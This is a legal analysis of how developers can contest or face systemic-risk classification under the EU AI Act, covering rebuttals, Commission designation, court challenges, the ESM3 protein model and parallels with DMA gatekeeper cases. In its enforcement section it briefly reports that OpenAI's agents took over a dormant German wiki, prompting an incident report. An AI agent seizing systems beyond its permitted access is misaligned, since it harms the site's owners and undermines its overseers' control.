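- the prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts, with complete records of the model's answers and reasoning
- the results of a serious attempt to get more out of the model, including some fine-tuning, preferably by outside evaluators
- the margin of error, and how far the model would have to improve to catch up
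- for an unfinished model, the forecast range, the smaller models behind it and a date for the first real results.

A developer that claims its capable model poses no systemic risk would have to test the model for each relevant risk with its safeguards turned off, compare it with older models, and show that others can't easily restore any capabilities the developer removed. The developer should also explain which characteristic of the model makes it safe, because passing many tests doesn't identify one.

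The developer of the 120-billion-parameter model could assemble the first kind of submission at a reasonable cost, since most of the benchmarks are cheap to run. Its 0.67 would leave too little room for error in a comparison with GPT-4o, but even the regulator's 1.38 would make a strong case in a comparison with the leading models of late 2026.

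## From notification to decision and court review

A developer usually has to decide whether to contest the classification before its model exists. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. As soon as the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and submit its arguments.

### Filing the arguments

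In the mandatory part of the notification, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at it, including any approximations. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer sends the notification and its arguments through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission also uses to receive incident reports.

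Suppose this developer completes its estimate on 1 February 2027, then notifies the Commission and starts training on 15 February. The 79-day run would end around 5 May. Because the model exceeds the threshold by only 8%, it would not pass 10^25 FLOP until about 29 April. The Commission would therefore have about ten weeks to decide before the model acquired systemic-risk status. If it accepted the developer's arguments in that time, the heavier duties would never apply. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cross the threshold a tenth of the way through its run.

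The drawback of a quick decision is that the Commission would have to rely on forecasts alone, and this developer's forecast is close to the GPT-4o bar.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the developer a draft decision. The developer can comment on the draft and see the Commission's file, except for other parties' business secrets and confidential information. The Commission has to give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

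By the time a draft arrives, the developer may have a finished model and real test results. If the developer submits those results, the Commission could hardly defend relying on a forecast instead, because EU law requires an authority to examine all the relevant facts carefully before it decides. The Commission might still refuse to consider them, since the Guidelines call for the information available "at the time of notification" and don't mention later evidence. It could also cite the General Court's refusal to consider ByteDance's late figures, but ByteDance produced those figures in court, after the Commission had decided.

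### What each outcome changes

A developer whose model has crossed the threshold must fulfil the duties while it waits for an answer to its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms the model's status from the moment the model met the condition, so a developer that ignored the duties in the meantime was in breach. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only from the day it informs the developer. If that day were 1 December 2027, the developer in the example would have had about seven months of duties for a model that turned out to be an exception.

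The rule on acceptance can be challenged. A developer that proves its model never had high-impact capabilities can argue that the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so the duties never applied. The Commission could reply that acceptance creates an exemption, and that developers would ignore their duties if acceptance cancelled earlier breaches. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't explain how a model without high-impact capabilities can meet a condition that requires them. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on this argument to skip the duties, because it would face fines if it lost. The argument also doesn't help a developer that concedes the capabilities and disputes only the risk.

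Acceptance isn't final either. The decision will require the developer to notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change the acceptance to a rejection. Additional reasoning training that brought the 120-billion-parameter model level with the leading models would be a substantial change. Even without a substantial change, the Commission can designate the model under Annex XIII.

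A developer whose challenge fails has no right to request reassessment when its model falls behind the most advanced models, because the procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII.

### Gaps in the procedure

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission to respond. If the Commission never responds, the model stays classified. The Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper, and ByteDance received its decision about nine weeks after notifying. In EU merger control, a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline.

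The European Commission has adopted detailed rules of procedure under the AI Act, but they don't cover rebuttals. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission has since drafted a second regulation, but it concerns AI systems, the products built on models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The table shows what a developer knows in advance when facing a fine but not when contesting its classification.

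| | Proceedings for a fine | Rebuttal under Article 52(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the Commission's draft or preliminary findings | At least 21 days | Not specified in Article 52 or the Guidelines |
| Length of the answer | Up to 50 pages, plus annexes with evidence | Not specified |
| Confidential documents in the file | Named outside lawyers and experts can normally see them unredacted | No arrangement specified |
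| Time limit for the Commission | Five years from the conduct, with extensions | None |

Confidential documents could cause the most trouble. The Commission may compare a model with rivals' unpublished results to decide whether it is among the most advanced. If the developer can't see those results, it can't check whether the models were given the same test under the same conditions. The arrangement for fines would solve this by letting outside experts examine the figures without passing them on to the developer. The Commission could adopt it for rebuttals without changing the Act.

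For now, a developer must rely on more general rights. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to a fair and impartial decision within a reasonable time, and to the hearing, file access and reasons that the Guidelines provide for. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, adds the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company its remedies and, except in urgent cases, give it at least ten working days to comment.

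Article 94 applies to providers of general-purpose models, and its text does not limit it to enforcement or investigations. The Commission could still object that the article is in the Act's enforcement chapter and that Recital 164 presents it as a safeguard in investigations. A developer given only a week to comment on a draft rejection could also cite Article 13 of the implementing regulation, which allows extensions of time limits set under the AI Act as a whole.

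### Testing the developer's claims

The Commission can check the developer's evidence by demanding access to the model under Article 92 and running its own tests.

Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also inspect and modify the system while using it. Officials could therefore test the model without its refusals, or fine-tune it to find out whether it has abilities that the developer's tests missed. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which questions the testers asked.

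The Commission can have independent experts do the testing. When it appoints them, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other providers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

Article 92 allows evaluations for two purposes: to assess compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, and to investigate the systemic risks of models classified as having them. It does not mention checking a rebuttal, but a model that has crossed the threshold keeps its classification while the Commission considers the developer's arguments, so an evaluation at that stage fits the second purpose. It fits less well once the Commission has accepted the arguments. Before training, only smaller models are available to test.

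With less effort, the Commission could check the developer's claims by sending a formal request for information under Article 91, asking it to confirm its most important benchmark results. This would make understating the model's capabilities much riskier, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such a request.

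How often the Commission will do any of this depends on its staff. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Rebuttals have the same weakness, and an undetected false claim in a rebuttal frees the provider from those duties altogether.

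### Challenging a rejection in court

A developer can ask the General Court to annul a rejection under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It has two months from the day it receives the decision, and the court's rules add ten days. For a rejection received on 1 June 2027, the last day would be 11 August. A developer that misses the deadline generally can't challenge the rejection later, for example when contesting a fine. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

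A developer can probably seek annulment of a rejection, although the Commission might argue that the rejection changes nothing because the model already had its status by law. An acceptance would have freed the developer from its duties, so a refusal affects its legal position, and the Guidelines attribute "legal effects" to both decisions. A developer can't separately challenge the draft letter, which is only a preparatory step. A developer that never notified because it believes its model is outside the rules has no decision to challenge until the Commission designates the model or fines the company.

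Judges decide questions of law for themselves, so they would not have to defer to the Commission on what "exceptionally" means, whether the "manifestly" test is lawful or whether safeguards can count. On complex technical assessments, they normally ask only whether the Commission made a manifest error. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that even this limited review requires judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusions.

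An older judgment, *Technische Universität München* (1991), is relevant to AI rebuttals because it concerned a technical comparison much like deciding whether one AI model matches others. A German university had imported an electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which depended on whether anyone in the European Community made an equivalent instrument. The Commission decided that someone did. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had to follow fair procedure especially carefully because it had so much discretion in technical matters. The court declared the decision invalid because the Commission's expert group lacked the necessary knowledge, the university had not been able to put its case, and the reasons were inadequate.

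If the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model reported a score of 0.67 and the Commission measured 1.38, the court would not rerun the benchmarks to decide which score was right. But it could well annul the decision if the Commission had used better prompts for this model than for the reference model, or had ignored the developer's explanation of the difference. An error that did not affect the outcome would not be enough, as in ByteDance's case.

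Winning in court would not remove the status. The judges can annul the rejection, but they can't accept the rebuttal in the Commission's place. The Commission would have to decide again, and until then the presumption would continue to apply. The court also judges a decision on the facts at the time the Commission made it, so the developer couldn't rely on much better models that rivals had released since. Even ByteDance's fast-tracked case took eight months at first instance.

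### Interim relief and silence

Going to court does not suspend the rejection. A developer can ask the court's president for interim measures, but must show that its case is plausible, that the measures are urgently needed to prevent serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in applying the law. Because money can make up for compliance costs later, they rarely count as irreparable harm unless they threaten the company's survival.

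Interim relief faces a further obstacle, because suspending a rejection would leave the model classified, as it was before the decision. The developer would need a provisional exemption from the duties, and judges are reluctant to grant by interim order what the authority has refused. A request to stop the publication or disclosure of trade secrets has better prospects, because nobody can restore their confidentiality afterwards.

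If the Commission doesn't answer, there is no decision to annul, but the developer can sue for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. The developer first waits a reasonable time, then formally calls on the Commission to decide. If the Commission hasn't taken a position within two months, the developer has another two months to sue. A letter saying that officials are still examining the file does not count as a position. A rejection does count, and the developer would then have to challenge the rejection instead of suing for failure to act.

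If the developer notified in mid-February 2027 and sent its formal call in mid-August, it could sue from mid-October, eight months after notifying. A win would only oblige the Commission to take some decision. The action is therefore most useful as a threat, because many officials would rather answer the formal call than explain their delay to a court.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office prefers informal contact to formal decisions. The European Commission has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, and its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". Formal powers are for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

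The Commission first used the powers in late August 2026. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests for information, but did not name them. The questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must have at least a working list of those providers.

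Safety incidents have taken up much of its attention since. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson called the AI Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could even recall models, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Article 55 requires such reports only for models with systemic risk, so OpenAI has presumably accepted that status for at least some of its models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents, Uuk reports.

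IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, before the powers began, a Commission spokesperson announced that the Commission would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed". The concern was cybersecurity, not classification.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began, so outsiders have to work out which models have the status. For instance, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) infers from the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and their position among the leading models, that both have it.

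No rebuttal is publicly known, nor is any decision accepting or rejecting one. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because developers file their arguments confidentially and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions. Without a list, outsiders can't distinguish a model that won an exception from one whose developer never notified the Commission. This secrecy hurts other developers most, because the first decisions would show them which arguments work.

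### Whether contesting is worth it

The missing list and the confidential procedure may hide a few cases, but developers have good reasons not to contest. The leading companies would have to tell the Commission that their models are not among the best while telling customers and investors the opposite. A small developer might even like to see its model on an official list beside those of OpenAI and Google.

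Disclosure is a second deterrent. A convincing case includes technical details that are often the developer's most valuable secrets. The Commission has to keep them confidential, but a cautious company may still not want them stored on anyone else's computers. The extra disclosure is smaller for developers that have signed the Code of Practice, because they already have to send the AI Office a report on each of their models with systemic-risk status. Much of the testing would be useful even if the rebuttal fails, since Article 55 would then require evaluations.

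Delay matters more, because the developer saves nothing until the Commission accepts. Say the duties cost EUR 200,000 a month, the model will stay on the market for 18 months after it acquires the status, and preparing the case costs EUR 500,000 with an even chance of success (all invented figures). If the Commission decides six months into that period, the expected saving is

0.5 × (18 − 6) × EUR 200,000 = EUR 1.2 million

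That is well worth the cost. If the Commission takes 15 months, the expected saving falls to EUR 300,000 and the developer loses money by contesting. The developer breaks even if the decision takes 13 months. The calculation overstates the benefit of contesting, because it treats the cost of the duties as monthly, and a developer that has already paid for better security can't get that money back.

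Developers close to the threshold can also take the simpler option of training on slightly less text. The developer of the 120-billion-parameter model could stay just below 10^25 FLOP this way, probably with very little loss of performance. It wouldn't need the Commission's agreement, although it would have to limit later training as well. Failing to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold is a much worse option. The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after a breach ends, and a failure to notify may well continue for as long as the model is on the market.

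Contesting makes the most sense for a developer whose model is well above the threshold, clearly behind the leaders and likely to stay in use for years. It makes even more sense if the developer publishes the model openly, because if it succeeded it would regain the three open-source exemptions and no longer have to manage the systemic risks of a model that anyone can copy and change.

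## Designation by the Commission and the request for reassessment

If the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model trains it on slightly less text and stops at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer no longer has to notify the Commission. But under Article 52(4), the Commission can still designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model never triggered the presumption.

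### What the Commission has to show

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It has to take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce. They concern three things:

- Scale: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute, which the Commission can also gauge from the cost, duration or energy use of training.
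- Capability: the types of input and output, and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations. These include how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.
- Reach: the model's impact on the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

The Act sets no weights or minimum scores for the criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a model can qualify without standing out on every criterion. The European Commission writes in an FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

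At this stage the burden of proof is on the Commission, which has to gather the evidence, hear the developer and give reasons that would survive a court's review. For the model at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, modest benchmark results would make a finding of equivalent capabilities hard to defend.

The model's reach might give the Commission a better argument. If the model had 12,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission could rely on the annex's presumption that 10,000 are enough for a high market impact. This is the only presumption in the Commission's favour, and it covers one of the seven criteria. The Commission could then argue that the model's impact is equivalent even though its capabilities are not. The developer would reply that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a popular but mediocre model can't pose them. But that reading would make the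 words "or an impact" almost redundant. The Commission has the better argument on the text, although a designation based on customer numbers alone would hardly be an overall assessment.

The Act is also unclear about how capable an "equivalent" model must be. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to high-impact capabilities, and therefore to the most advanced models, whereas Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". Many models far behind the most advanced ones now meet that threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the recital would make designation much easier. The article should prevail, because a recital can help to interpret an EU law but can't override it.

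### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. More than half of them (at least 31) must support a "qualified alert", according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

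Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. A developer could object if the Commission designated its model after an alert on the other ground, but the objection would probably fail because the Commission can designate a model without any alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* also describes alerts as a way to find models that may warrant systemic-risk status.

An alert may matter more for the investigation, because Article 92 doesn't clearly let the Commission test a model it is only considering designating. After an alert, however, Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which on a natural reading includes testing the model to decide whether to designate it.

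The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so for the first ten months it could designate models only on its own initiative. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alert.

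### Designation for failure to notify

Article 52(1) covers developers that should have notified the Commission but did not. If the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the presumption means that the Commission needs to establish only the compute. That may still take some work, because outside estimates are imprecise. Suppose outsiders use a model's benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 2.2, the average error Epoch AI found for this method, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25. Because that could be below or above the threshold, the Commission would need the developer's own records.

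Designation for failure to notify has harsher consequences for the developer than designation under Annex XIII. If a model passes the threshold on 29 April 2027 and the Commission designates it on 1 March 2028, the developer may already have been in breach for ten months, because the duties have applied since April 2027. The table compares the two kinds of designation with a rejected rebuttal, which resembles designation for failure to notify in most respects.

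| | Designation under Annex XIII | Designation for failure to notify | Rejected rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 52(4) | Article 52(1) | Article 52(3) |
| Does the compute presumption apply? | No | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP |
| Start of the duties | When the developer learns of the decision | When the model qualified | When the model qualified |
| Fine for not notifying | No | Possible, if intentional or negligent | No, if the developer notified on time |
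| Right to request reassessment | Yes | No | No |

If a distilled model matches the most capable models with only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, it has high-impact capabilities and qualifies automatically under Article 51(1)(a). But the European Commission writes in its Guidelines that, for now, only the compute threshold and the rule on large modifications trigger the duty to notify, so it could hardly fine the developer for failing to notify it.

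The Commission could still try to designate the model under Article 52(1), whose wording covers any model with systemic risks "of which it has not been notified". The duties would then apply retroactively from the day the model qualified, and the developer would have no right to reassessment. A developer that had followed the Guidelines could reasonably argue that the Commission should use Article 52(4) instead.

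### The case for designating ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues call designation the "easiest short-term remedy" for the gap they see around ESM3, the family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Their argument has five premises:

1. ESM3 could make a biological attack easier, because it could help with four of the seven steps: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.
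2. The Act is meant to address this kind of risk. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and the Code of Practice covers biological threats.
3. The Commission can treat ESM3 as general-purpose. Even the smallest version has more than a billion parameters. ESM3 can invent proteins, predict their structure, find sequences that fit a given structure and label their functions, and other software can build on it.
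4. Training compute below 10^25 FLOP is no obstacle, because Article 51(1)(b) is an alternative to the presumption.
5. The criteria in Annex XIII favour designation, because they mention biological sequences and ESM3 is a state-of-the-art model for protein design.

Modest help with several steps can add up. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the seven steps. The chance of completing all of them is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a model raised the chance to 60% for four steps, the overall chance would roughly double to 0.6^4 × 0.5^3, or about 1.6%.

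But nobody has shown that ESM3 gives that much help. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation, and they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and not based on measurements. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The Commission has to justify a designation, so it would need better evidence, such as an experiment comparing how well biologists work on a harmless protein with ESM3 and with older tools.

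The developer's strongest reply is that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, which would rule out designation. All of its tasks concern proteins. If several tasks within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature would also be general-purpose, yet the European Commission gives weather models as an example of models outside the rules. Meeting the billion-parameter threshold in Recital 98 doesn't prove that a model is general-purpose either. The Commission's example weather model uses 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the Commission considers typical for a billion-parameter model, so it could easily have more than a billion parameters.

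The Commission could answer that lawmakers would not have put biological sequences in Annex XIII if no model that works with them could ever qualify. That is a good point, but the words would still apply to a chatbot that can also read genetic sequences. The Guidelines do allow a model that fails the rule of thumb to qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. Even so, EU courts expect an authority to follow its own published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. A designation would be easier to defend if the Commission revised the Guidelines first. It can do this alone, and Qureshi and colleagues also recommend it.

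The developer could also ask which ESM3 model the Commission means. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the 7-billion- and 98-billion-parameter versions are available only through the company's own service, with safety filters. The concern about access therefore applies mostly to the smallest model, whose training compute was probably less than a thousandth of the threshold. The Commission can't justify a designation by combining the open access of one model with the abilities of another.

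The Commission has a stronger case on capabilities. The developer would argue that ESM3's abilities are far below those of the leading models because it can't write, program or reason in words. But Annex XIII refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests that the Commission may compare a protein model with other protein models.

If the Commission designated ESM3 on the present evidence, it would probably lose in court, most likely over whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues argue much more convincingly that someone should have to assess such models than that the Act already allows this. They suggest amending the Act so that Annex XIII applies to models that are not general-purpose. That would solve the problem properly, but it would require the full legislative procedure.

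Designation would also come too late for the open version, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. ESM3 dates from 2024, so its developer probably has until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

### What a request for reassessment needs

If the Commission did designate ESM3, its developer could later ask for a reassessment under Article 52(5). The developer must wait at least six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. For a designation on 1 March 2027, the earliest date for a request would be 1 September. The Commission must take the request into account but is not required to reassess the model. Neither Article 52 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for its answer, and the developer's systemic-risk duties continue in the meantime.

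If the Commission reassessed the model and maintained the designation on 1 December 2027, the developer could ask again from 1 June 2028. The Act sets this second waiting period only after a reassessment, so if the Commission refused to reassess, the developer could apparently try again as soon as it had new reasons.

The most obvious new reason is that other models have become more capable. This works well against a designation based on capabilities, because the model is compared with others that keep improving. It is less convincing for ESM3, because newer protein models would not make ESM3 any less useful to an attacker, and the Commission could say that the danger is unchanged. The developer's answer would be stronger if the newer models were just as easy to download, because ESM3 would then add little to the existing danger.

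A drop in use helps a developer's request for reassessment only if the Commission relied on the model's reach when designating it. Suppose the number of registered business users falls from 12,000 to 7,000. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact once it "has been made available" to 10,000 such users, which, read literally, could include former customers. But the test under Article 52(5) is whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, so current users should matter more.

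Withdrawing a model is a strong reason for reassessment if the model ran only on the developer's own servers, but a weak one if others have copies. A developer could also retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. It would also have to withdraw the older version, because the European Commission treats all the developer's later changes as part of the same model. New filters would probably not be enough, since the Commission already refuses to accept safeguards in a rebuttal.

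A new study of an unchanged model is harder to classify because it measures abilities the model already had when it was designated. The sensible solution would be to accept the study only if the developer could not reasonably have produced it before the designation. Otherwise, developers could hold back evidence and use the reassessment as a second hearing.

### Errors in the original decision

If the Commission used a faulty benchmark or miscounted the users, the error already existed on the day of the designation, so it is hard to describe as a reason that has arisen since. The developer should raise it in court rather than wait for the reassessment. For a designation received on 1 March 2027, the deadline for going to court would be 11 May, almost four months before the developer could first request a reassessment.

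The text is less clear about an error that nobody could have known about, for example if a laboratory withdrew its test results a year later. The developer could argue that the withdrawal is a new reason. The Commission would find it awkward to disagree, because the implementing regulation allows it to reopen closed fine proceedings if its decision rested on incorrect information. It would be unfair if such discoveries counted only against developers. The Commission could also correct its mistake without a request, as nothing in Article 52 prevents it from withdrawing a designation.

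### When a rebuttal failed and the model has aged

Suppose the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model kept to its original plan of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission rejected its rebuttal in 2027. By 2029 the model is far behind the leaders, but the developer has no right to request a reassessment, because Article 52(5) refers only to designations under Article 52(4). It would have that right if it had used 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, about 8% less compute, and the Commission had designated the model.

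The developer could argue that the status has lapsed, since Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities and this one no longer does. That would be risky because training compute never goes down, so the presumption and the Commission's rejection still apply, and a developer that stopped fulfilling its duties could be fined. The developer also can't easily submit a second rebuttal, because Article 52(2) requires the arguments to come with the notification, and the Act doesn't provide for a second notification of an unchanged model.

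The developer's best option is to ask the Commission to withdraw the rejection because the facts have changed. Article 52(6) supports the request because it requires the Commission to keep its list of models with systemic risk up to date, which makes little sense if models can never leave it. The developer could also rely on equal treatment, a general principle of EU law under which authorities must not treat comparable cases differently without good reason. There seems to be no good reason to give one ageing model a way off the list and deny it to an almost identical one.

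A higher compute threshold would also help by removing the presumption, although the Commission might still have to withdraw its earlier decision. In the meantime, the Commission could announce in its Guidelines that it will review rejections on the same terms as designations. The Guidelines already provide for turning an acceptance into a rejection when the facts change, and the Commission would need no more power to do the reverse.

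## Which platform companies have escaped gatekeeper status

Companies have been contesting gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) since 2023, and have succeeded for at least twelve services, including Gmail, Bing and Apple Maps. No rebuttal under the AI Act is publicly known.

Most of the companies behind those services are still gatekeepers for others, because the Commission designates a company for particular services. Microsoft, for example, has the extra duties for Windows and LinkedIn but not for its Edge browser.

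### What the thresholds stand for

The DMA covers certain "core platform services", such as search engines, browsers, messaging apps and social networks. The table gives the three conditions for gatekeeper status and the threshold at which the law presumes each is met.

| Condition | Threshold for the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least EUR 7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least EUR 75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
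| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

The user thresholds are fixed, but whether a service is an important gateway depends partly on its rivals. A browser with 50 million users matters less to businesses if another browser has ten times the traffic. The AI Act likewise combines a fixed number, 10^25 FLOP, with a comparison to the most advanced models.

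Where the reasons for a release are known, the company won by showing that its service was not an important gateway. Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide-and-Seek* notes that none of the February 2024 releases rested on the other two conditions for gatekeeper status.

### Services released without an investigation

For seven services, the Commission accepted the company's arguments straight away, without opening the market investigation that Article 3(5) allows.

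The first three services to escape designation were Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser, in September 2023. CDE Almería's *The European Commission has designated six gatekeepers* reports that Samsung avoided gatekeeper status altogether. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission accepted that Alphabet and Microsoft did not control their email users' activities in a way that made those users dependent on the service. It also accepted that Samsung's browser did not strongly lock in its users and that Samsung could not use it to promote its other digital services.

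Wolters Kluwer calls this practice irregular, because the Commission rejected similar arguments from ByteDance. The criticism is fair, since Samsung's arguments were about how its service works, not its size. But size may explain the different results. Samsung's browser had about 3.4% of web page views in Europe in 2022, while TikTok had almost three times the required number of users.

In 2024 the Commission also decided, without an investigation, not to designate the advertising services of TikTok and X. It did the same for Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 5 February 2026, ten weeks after Apple notified them. The key issue was again whether the services were important gateways, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026).

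### Services released after an investigation

The European Commission cleared five other services only after investigating them. It cleared Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising in February 2024, and the social network X that October. The table shows the main figures for the first four, from the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2024) on Microsoft and Wolters Kluwer's account of the iMessage decision.

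| Service | Scale | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 5.8% of web page views in Europe, December 2022 | Chrome 59%, Safari 22% |
| Bing | About 3.3% of clicks on search results in the EU, 2020 to 2022 | Google Search over 90% |
| Microsoft Advertising | Under 5% of use in the EU, 2022 | Alphabet and Meta earned 16 to 40 times as much from online advertising |
| iMessage | Under 0.2% of conversations between businesses and consumers on internet messaging services in the European Economic Area, 2020 | No figure for a single rival |

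Edge's figures were convincing partly because they did not depend on Microsoft's own data. When the European Commission questioned companies, some objected that Microsoft's source, StatCounter, tracked only a limited number of websites. The Commission then compared StatCounter with two other sources, which put Edge at 5.6% and 5.8%. It also asked businesses that rely on browsers to reach their users how important Edge was. Fewer than a third considered it important or crucial, and about a third considered it less relevant or not relevant.

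The best argument against Microsoft was that it used Windows to push people towards Edge. The browser came pre-installed and showed messages discouraging users who tried to download another one. But even on Windows, Edge accounted for only 20% to 30% of the time people spent in browsers, compared with 50% to 60% for Chrome. The Commission concluded that these advantages had not made Edge an important gateway.

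Another argument was that Microsoft cannot decide by itself how websites must be built to work in Edge, because Edge displays them with Blink, a browser engine from the Chromium project.

Bing had more than 45 million users in the EU in an average month, but fewer than 45 million on an average day. Microsoft wanted the Commission to count daily users. The Commission refused because the DMA defines users differently. But it accepted that monthly user numbers were a poor measure of how intensively people used Bing, and relied on searches and clicks instead.

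Bing's small share of searches was enough for it to escape designation, even though the investigation did not support all of Microsoft's arguments. For example, it did not support the claim that websites blocked Bing's indexing software much more often than Google's.

Apple also argued that iMessage was not the kind of messaging service the DMA covers, according to the General Court's judgment on Apple's challenge. An AI developer makes a similar argument when it claims that its model is not general-purpose. Apple lost this argument in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* (2026), although the Commission had already decided not to designate iMessage because of its limited use. The service remains in a category the DMA regulates, so the Commission could reconsider it if its use grew.

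### Opera's challenge to the Edge decision

Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued because designation would have forced Microsoft to offer Edge users a choice of browsers. Opera was entitled to sue but lost on every point, according to *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the General Court of the European Union's press release on the judgment.

Opera argued that the Commission had done a market-share analysis, even though companies may not base a rebuttal on market definition. The judges disagreed, PPC Land reports, because comparing how much people use different browsers does not require defining a market. Opera also argued that Edge mattered on personal computers, even if few people used it on phones. The court said that the DMA treats web browsers as a single category, whatever the device.

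That reply could help an AI developer whose model trails the leaders overall but matches them in one field, such as programming. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't divide models by field either. The analogy is imperfect because the DMA is about a browser's overall importance to businesses, whereas a single dangerous ability may be enough to cause the harm the AI Act is meant to prevent.

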